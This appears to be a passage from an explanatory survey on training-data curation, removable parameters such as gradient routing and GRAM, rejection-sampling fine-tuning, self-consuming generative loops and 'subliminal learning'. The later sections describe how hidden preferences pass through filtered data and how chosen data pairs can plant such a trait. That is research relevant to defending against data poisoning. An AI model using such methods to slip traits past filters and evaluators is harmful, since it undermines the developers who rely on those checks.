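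Undoing a change to a selector is just as simple. The developer restores the old version, and it applies from the next request. The developer can also try a new selector on 1% of requests before using it on the rest. Anthropic reversed Fable 5's hidden safeguard, which operated outside the weights, in less than two days.

A developer who hosts a curated model can also undo the curation quickly by switching back to the previous weights. But this also undoes every other change in the new model, including improvements the developer wants to keep. To restore only the missing subject, the developer has to train the new model on the removed documents. Neither method changes copies that people have already downloaded.

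Evidence conflicts on how well a model learns a subject introduced only at the end of training. *Beyond Data Filtering* cites two studies suggesting that later fine-tuning may work less well than including the data in pretraining. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained a model without four specialist subjects and then fine-tuned it on one subject at a time. It learned each subject about as well as a model trained on that subject from the start. But each subject made up only about 40 million tokens, compared with 16 billion of general text, and the researchers acknowledge that such small additions favour late training. Restoring a small subject may therefore be fairly easy, but we can infer little from this about restoring a large one.

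### The price of discarded data

Discarding data causes a hidden loss if the model could have learned something useful from it. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto tested this with a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. They compared the whole sample with five filtered versions, made with filters that other developers use to improve quality.

| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
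|---|---|
| At least two common English words, such as "the" or "with" | 50.4% |
| Little repetition | 45.3% |
| English pages only | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb, which combines these and similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline, which adds deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

For each version, they trained models with between 15 million and a billion parameters for different lengths of time, often with many passes through the same data. They measured the loss on three collections of cleaner text and compared the best result from each version, regardless of how much compute training took.

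The unfiltered sample gave the worst results with little computing power but the best with enough. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered version, and larger models reached this point sooner. For the model with 15 million parameters, the unfiltered sample seemed unlikely ever to beat four of the five filters. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can process bad text in parts of the network that don't interfere with what it learns from good text, while a small model lacks the capacity to do this.

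The comparison put the strictest filter at a disadvantage because it left only about 14 million tokens. The researchers therefore ran another test with 100 million tokens for that filter, and the unfiltered sample still did better with a large enough model and enough training.

They also added text that was meant to be useless, in the form of documents with their words in random order. This made small models worse, but the model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with twice as much scrambled text as normal text than with the normal text alone. Scrambled documents still show which words tend to occur together. The benefit disappeared at the start of a document, where the model has no context to indicate whether the words will be in order.

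To test whether this would hold for the whole web, the researchers varied the sample size up to 10 billion tokens and compared unfiltered data with RefinedWeb. With larger samples, unfiltered data needed much more training to give better results than RefinedWeb. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass through the smallest sample, but about ten through the largest. Extending the trend to a collection of 240 trillion tokens, they estimate that unfiltered data would give better results at about $10^{30}$ operations. This is 2,000 times as many as the largest current runs use, by their own estimate, and ten times as many as a forecast they cite for 2030.

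Two ways of fitting the trend gave similar estimates, but both extend it to a collection 24,000 times larger than any the team tested. The team also used only one kind of network and didn't fine-tune the models afterwards. They still expect filtering to matter when computing power is scarce, and every training run today is short of computing power for a collection of this size.

Better filters may also delay the point at which filtering stops helping. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) compared web data from different quality tiers. After filtering, data from just below the top tier gave a 13.7% lower loss on two programming tests than unfiltered top-tier data, and did better on mathematics at every amount of compute tested. This fits one part of Mohri's result, since a developer who discards everything below the top tier loses useful text. It also shows that careful filtering can still improve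 a model without more training compute.

These studies help a developer who filters for safety estimate the value of the documents the filter removes. When computing power is limited, the developer can replace them with other documents and lose little. Once the model has trained on all the available data several times, every useful document removed is a loss. The loss should usually be smaller for a safety filter, because O'Brien's strong filter removed about 8% of the documents, while the quality filters in the table removed between half and 98% of the tokens. It could still be large for neighbouring subjects if the filter removes most of what the model could learn about them.

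Neither study tests whether filtering makes a model safer. Mohri's team measured how well their models predicted clean text and answered ordinary questions, and a model could improve on both while learning something dangerous. If large models can learn from poorly written pages, they can presumably learn unwanted facts from them too. A developer who wants to remove a subject therefore has little reason to keep documents about it just because they are badly written.

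The researchers also distinguish useless text from false text. A model trained on many pages that give Copenhagen as the capital of France may learn the wrong capital, however large the model is. They looked for such errors by having a language model compare web pages with exam questions on four subjects. On average, a question about astronomy had 2.03 pages that supported the correct answer and 0.14 that contradicted it. In each of the other three subjects, supporting pages also outnumbered contradicting ones by more than ten to one. A filter for false statements would have little to remove in these subjects, but the researchers looked at only four and chose them partly because their keywords are rare.

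### Removable parameters

A developer can keep data on an unwanted subject by confining what the model learns from it to removable parameters, as Rajan and colleagues did for images. The developer then pays for one training run instead of two to get two models, one with knowledge of the subject and one mostly without it, and can give them to different users.

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a general way to do this. During normal training, every example can change every parameter. The program calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each parameter that would improve the model's prediction. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes, depending on the example. If texts about viruses can change only a small, chosen part of the network, much of what the model learns about viruses ends up there. The developer deletes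 that part after training.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to write about forests and trees. They used a method called gradient routing, in which they added extra parameters to the network, directed what the model learned from words in the forest stories into those parameters, and deleted the parameters at the end. When the researchers had labelled all the forest stories, leaving those stories out of the training data made the ability hardest to restore by retraining. When some labels were missing, gradient routing worked better. However, gradient routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data they routed.

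Missing labels matter less because of an effect the researchers call absorption. Once the chosen parameters have learned from labelled forest stories, they also help predict similar stories without labels. The rest of the network then makes fewer errors on those stories, so training teaches it less about forests. In a larger model, the team routed only the word "California" to one position in the network's internal signals, but related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that position.

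*Beyond Data Filtering* improved on the method and measured its cost. The researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each layer for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved parameters. For some of the other articles, the researchers switched these parameters off so that the model learned to work without them.

After the researchers removed the reserved parameters, the model's general knowledge matched that of an ordinary model trained with about 5% less computing power. Its knowledge of biology matched that of a model trained with only 1% of the computing power. Data filtering did not reduce general knowledge, because the filtered models were trained on other articles in the time saved. But relearning biology took as much text after removing the parameters as after the strictest data filter, and about seven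 times as much as after RMU, which suppresses knowledge in a finished model.

The version that kept its biology parameters only matched an ordinary model trained with 15% of the computing power on biology, so trusted users would have received a poor biology assistant. Letting biology articles change more of the shared parameters raised this to 70%, but also left more biology knowledge in the model after the biology parameters were removed. That version matched a model trained with 12% of the computing power, compared with about 5% for data filtering. The developer therefore has to balance how well the model helps trusted users with biology against how much it can still help everyone else with it.

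Roland's team extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, gives each layer a large core that is always active and a smaller module for each specialist subject. Text about a subject always trains that subject's module and sometimes also trains the core. The developer can switch any combination of modules on or off when the model is used.

With four subjects, GRAM needed one training run, while data filtering needed five: one for general text alone and one for general text plus each subject. In a test on children's stories, the GRAM model learned the subjects it was allowed to keep as well as an ordinary model trained with 95% of the computing power. The figure for separate filtered models was 96%. GRAM's four modules can be switched on in 16 combinations, so it saves more training runs if customers need several subjects together. Switching on all four didn't make the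 model noticeably worse at virology, the subject the researchers used for this comparison.

GRAM also worked better than data filtering when labels were missing. When the researchers labelled only half the training data, the filtered model performed as well on the unwanted subjects as an ordinary model trained with 85% of the computing power. The figure for GRAM was 60%, so it was still far from removing the subjects.

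Roland and colleagues tested models with up to 5 billion parameters and found that removal was more effective in larger models with both GRAM and data filtering. They trained each model with 2 billion or more parameters only once, so chance may have affected those results. Their test of resistance to further training used about half a million tokens, compared with 300 million in O'Brien's. They didn't test whether the separation survives instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, which most developers apply before release.

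Removable modules combine some of the advantages of selection and curation. A host can switch a module on for a vetted biologist and off for other customers without loading another model. The developer can also delete the module before publishing the weights. But the developer must choose the modules' subjects before training, so removing a logo that nobody anticipated still requires a selector or more training.

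Switching modules also requires a reliable way to decide who may use them. *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026) works with models that contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. It hides the private experts from the router unless the request has the right authorisation. The paper warns against relying on the router itself for security, because recent attacks have targeted routers.

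## What happens when selected samples become the training data?

A developer can combine selection and curation by training a model on the best of its own samples, a method called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The developer generates and discards the extra samples once, for training, and each later request needs only one sample. Repeating the process strengthens the effect of selection but can narrow the range of what the model produces. The samples can also pass on traits that a selector can't detect in any one of them.

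### From sampling to training

Lambert describes the procedure in four steps. The developer chooses a set of prompts, often the ones from an earlier round of fine-tuning. The model generates several samples for each prompt, and a reward model scores them. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring samples, using the same loss as for any other examples. The developer can repeat the process with the improved model. Lambert notes that well-known projects such as WebGPT and Llama 2 Chat used the method, but that it still has no standard recipe.

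One choice the recipe leaves open is what "highest-scoring" means. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four samples for each:

| Prompt | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| E | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

If the developer keeps the best sample for each prompt, the training set covers all five prompts. Keeping the five best samples overall gives a higher average score, but the set then has two samples for prompt C and none for prompt E. This second rule may drop the prompts on which the model most needs training.

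Lambert suggests training a second model on randomly chosen samples for comparison. If the model trained on high-scoring samples is no better, the reward model isn't providing a useful signal, and any improvement comes from the extra training.

Suppose a developer builds a training set by drawing 16 samples for each of 10,000 prompts and keeping one per prompt. The developer discards 150,000 of the 160,000 samples. A service that delivered a million answers a day using best-of-16 would discard 15 million samples daily, a hundred times as many. But the trained model's outputs reach customers unchecked unless the developer also runs a selector on them.

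### Imitating best-of-n

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, asked whether best-of-n is a good target for a model to imitate. They looked for the distribution with the highest win rate at each KL divergence from the original model. If $u(y)$ is the percentile of output $y$ among the original model's samples, the best possible distribution is

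$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)\,e^{c\,u(y)}$$

where $c$ sets how far it moves from the original. Best-of-n multiplies the original probability by $n\,u^{n-1}$ instead, which turns out to be nearly as good. The largest gap is at two draws, where best-of-n wins 66.7% of the time and the best distribution with the same divergence wins about 67.6%.

The simplest way to imitate best-of-n is to fine-tune on the best sample of each batch. With unlimited data this would reproduce the best-of-n distribution exactly, but Gui and colleagues saw only a marginal improvement. Their method, BoNBoN, also learns from the worst sample in each batch.

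It relies on a quantity they can calculate in advance. Because best-of-n multiplies probabilities by $n\,u^{n-1}$, it increases the log-ratio between the probabilities of the best and worst samples by $(n-1)\ln(u_{\text{best}}/u_{\text{worst}})$. On average, this is

$$(n-1)\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n-1}\right)$$

or about 18.2 for eight draws. One part of the training loss pushes the log-ratio towards this value, and the other makes the best samples more probable. The second part is necessary because the ratio can also rise when both samples become less probable, as long as the worst one falls further. When the researchers trained on the ratio alone, the lost probability tended to go to very long answers.

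BoNBoN was tested on dialogue and summarisation with Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. With eight draws per prompt in training, the dialogue model won about 85% of comparisons with the original model, while best-of-8 should win 88.9%. By the formula for win rates, best-of-n needs between five and six draws to reach 85%, while the trained model needs only one. Other training methods with similar win rates changed the answers more, in some cases nearly doubling their average length.

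A reward model, rather than people, ranked the training samples and decided the comparisons. The 85% therefore measures how well the trained model imitates selection, but doesn't show what happens when the reward model's scores differ from what people want.

Training can fall much further short of selection on harder tasks. In Kruszewski and colleagues' 2025 experiment with mathematical proofs, training towards the filtered distribution raised single-attempt accuracy from 55.3% to 61.8%, while selecting from up to 256 attempts found a correct proof for 86.5% of the problems.

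### Detoxifying a model with its own text

Developers can fine-tune a model on clean text taken from the web or generated by the model itself. *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2022) compared the two sources on models with 126 million to 530 billion parameters.

They first had each model generate texts without a prompt and picked the 25,000 least toxic according to Perspective API. They cut these texts in half, used the first halves as prompts, and had the model generate four continuations for each. From these 100,000 samples, they kept the least toxic 50,000 and fine-tuned the model on them. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on 150,000 web documents, the least toxic 2% of a larger collection. The paper's summary calls the self-generated set a third smaller, but according to its tables,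 the set was a third of the size.

The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 short continuations was toxic. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss per token on ordinary text, so lower is better. Accuracy is the average on nine general tests.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | All prompts | Toxic prompts | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | None | 59% | 90% | 10.18 | 54.3% |
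| 1.3 billion | Web documents | 43% | 79% | 10.40 | 54.7% |
| 1.3 billion | Own samples | 37% | 77% | 11.19 | 54.4% |
| 530 billion | None | 59% | 88% | 6.27 | 64.6% |
| 530 billion | Web documents | 49% | 82% | 7.32 | 63.4% |
| 530 billion | Own samples | 43% | 80% | 7.86 | 62.6% |

Training on the models' own samples reduced toxicity more than training on the web documents at every model size, although Perspective API rated the web documents as less toxic. Wang and colleagues suggest that the samples cover the texts the model is most likely to write, so training on them changes its usual behaviour directly. The samples also match the conditions of generation, when the model continues its own text instead of a person's.

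Training on the model's own samples raised perplexity more than training on the web documents did. For the largest model, the researchers reduced this increase by keeping the original weights fixed and training small added layers, called adapters. When trained this way on its own samples, the model produced toxic text for 41% of prompts and had a perplexity of 7.22, better on both measures than the fully fine-tuned model in the web-document row.

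Human ratings showed a smaller benefit. For each of 300 prompts, the researchers asked people to rate the continuation that Perspective API scored as most toxic among each model's 25. For the largest model, people's average toxicity score fell from 0.42 to 0.40 after training on web documents and to 0.38 after training on its own samples. The researchers had also used Perspective API to choose the training data, so part of the larger fall in its scores may reflect the model learning to produce text that this particular classifier scores as less toxic.

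Training on selected samples also reduced toxicity much less than selection itself when the prompt was toxic. If every toxic prompt carried the same risk, the fall from 90% to 77% in the 1.3-billion-parameter model would mean about a third fewer toxic continuations. In a similar test on a model of nearly the same size, DeepMind's output filter removed about four fifths. Training probably did less because Wang's samples all came from harmless prompts or no prompt, so the training data contained no examples of a toxic prompt followed by a harmless continuation.

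The variety of the training samples mattered as well as their low toxicity. When the researchers generated all the samples from the single least toxic prompt, the samples had an average toxicity score of only 0.0004. But the model fine-tuned on them produced toxic text for 52% of prompts, compared with 37% when the samples came from many prompts.

### Repeated rounds

A second round starts from a model that has already learned from the first, so the effective number of draws multiplies. If a model perfectly learns the best-of-4 distribution and the developer applies best-of-4 to it again, the result is the best-of-16 distribution of the original model. Three rounds give best-of-64, and five give best-of-1,024. With perfect learning each time, $t$ rounds of best-of-n are equivalent to a single round with $n^t$ draws.

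Retraining on selected samples is an efficient way to reach rare outputs. Suppose the original model draws a runner from overhead once in 10,000 pictures, and the selector always picks that view when it appears. The view would make up about 10% of pictures after five rounds of best-of-4 selection and retraining, and 81% after seven. The developer needs enough samples in the early rounds for the view to appear at all. A first training set of 10,000 pictures, chosen from 40,000, would contain about four examples.

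The selector's mistakes multiply in the same way. In the earlier example, one picture in 1,000 has a worthless texture that gets the top score. Average quality would be 0.80 after one round of best-of-4, 0.93 after two, 0.92 after three, 0.77 after four and 0.36 after five. A developer who looks at the results only after the second round would see no sign that quality is about to fall.

Such loops can also form without anyone planning them. Midjourney, an image generator, offers four pictures for each prompt, and users ask for a larger version of the one they like. JourneyDB, a public dataset, consists of these enlarged pictures. A developer who trains on it is training on the users' selections.

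Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out where this leads. In their model, a user sees $K$ samples and picks one with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is how much the user likes it. The next model learns perfectly from the chosen samples alone. They prove that

$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[e^{r}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{t}[e^{r}] + \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{t}[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}}$$

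where $r_*$ is the highest score the original model can reach. The average keeps rising as long as the scores vary, and the process stops only when every output has the same score. For very large $K$, $t$ rounds have exactly the same effect as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength $\beta = 1/t$, so each round loosens the tie to the original model.

Repeatedly training models on the outputs users select can turn a mild preference into near uniformity. Suppose half of a model's beach pictures show sunset and half show midday, and users would choose sunset in 60% of direct comparisons. If users pick one picture from each set of four and each new model trains only on their choices, the share of sunsets rises to 57.5% after one round and about 96% after ten, even though users may never have wanted nearly every picture to show a sunset.

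Ferbach and colleagues demonstrated this with CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes such as planes, cats and ships. In each round, their model generated 50,000 pictures, a simulated user chose 2,500 of them using a score, and the model trained on those. When the score was a classifier's confidence that a picture showed a plane, the model generated almost only planes within ten rounds. When the score was the classifier's confidence in any class, the class proportions still became more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

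Adding real data to the training set can limit the drift. On CIFAR-10, with two real pictures for every generated one, the classes stayed roughly equal and the average score still rose before levelling off. Ferbach and colleagues also prove a limit on the drift, but only when generated pictures make up less than $1/K$ of the training data, where $K$ is the number of pictures users choose among. With four pictures to choose from, that is less than a quarter. The CIFAR-10 result lies well outside that range, so the real data helped more than the theory guarantees.

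This protection has limits. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), attackers made some of the choices to mislead the training, and a small amount of real data wasn't enough to defend against them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) drops the assumption that users' tastes stay fixed. If people come to like what the model shows them, their preferences can drift along with the model, and variety can collapse. Real data again stabilises the process, and the paper gives a method for choosing which real data to add and how much.

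The narrowing also depends on how the selector scores acceptable outputs. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if the original model gives some probability to outputs with the top score, repeated selection and retraining converges to the original distribution restricted to those outputs. If the selector gives every acceptable output the same score, this is the filtered distribution described earlier, with all its variety. A perfect pass-or-fail test therefore has its full effect in one round, because every later sample passes. A selector that ranks acceptable outputs against each other keeps narrowing the distribution until only the highest-scoring outputs are left.

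Chance can also narrow the range of outputs, even when samples are checked. Suppose a style of drawing appears once in 1,000 samples and each training set contains 2,500 samples. Even if the selector treats every style equally, a training set has about an 8% chance of containing no example of this style. A model that imitated that training set perfectly would never draw the style again, so no selector could bring it back. Larger training sets make such losses rarer, and so does keeping the original data in them.

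### Traits that pass through a filter

The examples so far assume that a selector can recognise what it is meant to remove. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported a case in which it can't. They told a language model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, such as owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every continuation that contained anything except numbers in the requested format, then fine-tuned another copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. The student was never given the instruction about owls, but often named owls when asked for its favourite animal.

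In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with cats and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight language model. Using 25,800 number lists, they compared full fine-tuning, which can change every weight freely, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a restricted change to each weight matrix. The student named cats 3% of the time after full fine-tuning, about as often as an untrained model, and 87% of the time with the most restricted form of LoRA.

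Researchers disagree about what this difference means. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect was strongest at intermediate levels of restriction and absent with full fine-tuning. They concluded that it was a fragile side effect of LoRA. Feng and colleagues point out that Nief's team used the same learning rate (the size of each training step) at every level of restriction. When Feng's team tuned it separately for each level, the most restricted students picked up the preference most strongly. Students trained on 500,000 lists picked it up with full fine-tuning too.

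Feng's results favour the view that LoRA isn't necessary, but the team chose the learning rates that produced the strongest preference, so the effect may be smaller in a typical training run. The finding about quantity may matter most to developers. Two passes over 25,800 different lists affected the less restricted students more than 40 passes over 10,000 lists, so producing more synthetic data can make the problem worse.

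### Does the student need the same base model?

Cloud and Le's team attributed the effect to the teacher and student starting from the same weights. The instruction or training that gives the teacher its preference shifts its outputs in a particular way. When the student learns to imitate those outputs, even on an unrelated task, its weights tend to move in a direction that also reproduces the preference. The same numbers needn't have this effect on a model with different starting weights, and the team found no transfer when the teacher and student started from different weights.

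In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this condition with small Pythia models that differed in their starting weights, the order of their training data, or both. They compared each student with controls trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The table shows how many students favoured the animal more than every control did, and those students' median increase in the probability of naming it.

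| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median increase in those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared base model is therefore not necessary, but it makes the effect far stronger. Some of the transfer between different models appeared only after long training that made the students worse at ordinary language. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), training a Qwen student on number lists from an OLMo model didn't increase its preference for cats, dogs or tigers.

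Rejection-sampling fine-tuning usually meets the condition, because the samples come from the model the developer is training or from a later version of it. Suppose a developer samples from a version with a special instruction or an unnoticed fault, filters out every visible sign of it, and trains the original version on the rest. The experiments suggest that the original could still pick up the resulting trait. Those experiments mostly tested simple preferences in language models, so they don't show whether an image model's habit of drawing herons could also pass through filtered samples.

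### Why judging samples one at a time misses it

Tang and colleagues found that much of the signal can lie in how often the teacher uses each number. They counted the first numbers in 10,000 of the teacher's lists, then built artificial lists by drawing every number at random with those frequencies. These lists had no meaningful order and no connection to the prompts, but training Pythia models on them still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect.

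A selector that reads one list at a time has almost no chance of noticing such a difference. Suppose an ordinary model writes 823 once in every 1,000 numbers, and the teacher writes it 1.2 times in every 1,000. About 1% of the ordinary model's ten-number lists would contain 823, compared with 1.2% of the teacher's, and a list from either would look normal. Across 25,800 lists, the expected counts are 258 and 310, a difference of more than three standard deviations. To find it, someone would need the whole collection and a comparable one from an unaffected model.

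Frequencies don't explain the whole effect. In OLMo models, the artificial lists kept only 5% to 36% of it. Earlier studies of larger instruction-following models found that shuffling the numbers between lists removed most of the effect, so the order of the numbers or their connection to the prompt seems to matter more in those models.

Selection can even create the signal when the teacher writes nothing. Feng and colleagues describe a method called logit-linear selection, which starts from an existing dataset of better and worse answers to the same prompts. For each pair, it measures how much an instruction such as "You really love owls" increases the teacher's preference for the better answer:

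$$w = \ln\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x, s)}{\pi(y^- \mid x, s)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi(y^- \mid x)}$$

Here $s$ is the instruction, and $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the better and worse answers. The method keeps the pairs with the highest $w$. A student trained on these pairs can pick up the love of owls, even though every answer was already in the dataset. A reward model with an unnoticed bias could conceivably have a similar effect when it chooses training samples.

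In related experiments, teachers answered ordinary questions instead of listing numbers, and a language model removed answers with even subtle signs of the preference. Students still acquired the preference, but later work found that people and language models could often identify it from the filtered answers. A better filter might have helped in those cases.

More complex abilities also seem harder to pass on through samples alone. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher learned a numerical prediction task and then produced 260,000 filtered texts about other things. A student learned part of the skill when it trained on the teacher's full probabilities for each next token, even with the filtered tokens masked out. It failed when it trained only on the tokens the teacher had written, as rejection-sampling fine-tuning normally does.

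Since the samples may look harmless, the developer also has to test the trained model, and a narrow test can miss the trait. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked to name their favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal when answering everyday questions. Results can also depend on the instructions that accompany the question. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a student gave wolves as its answer 50.4% of the time when the test included the standard instruction used in training, and 12.9% of the time when it didn't.
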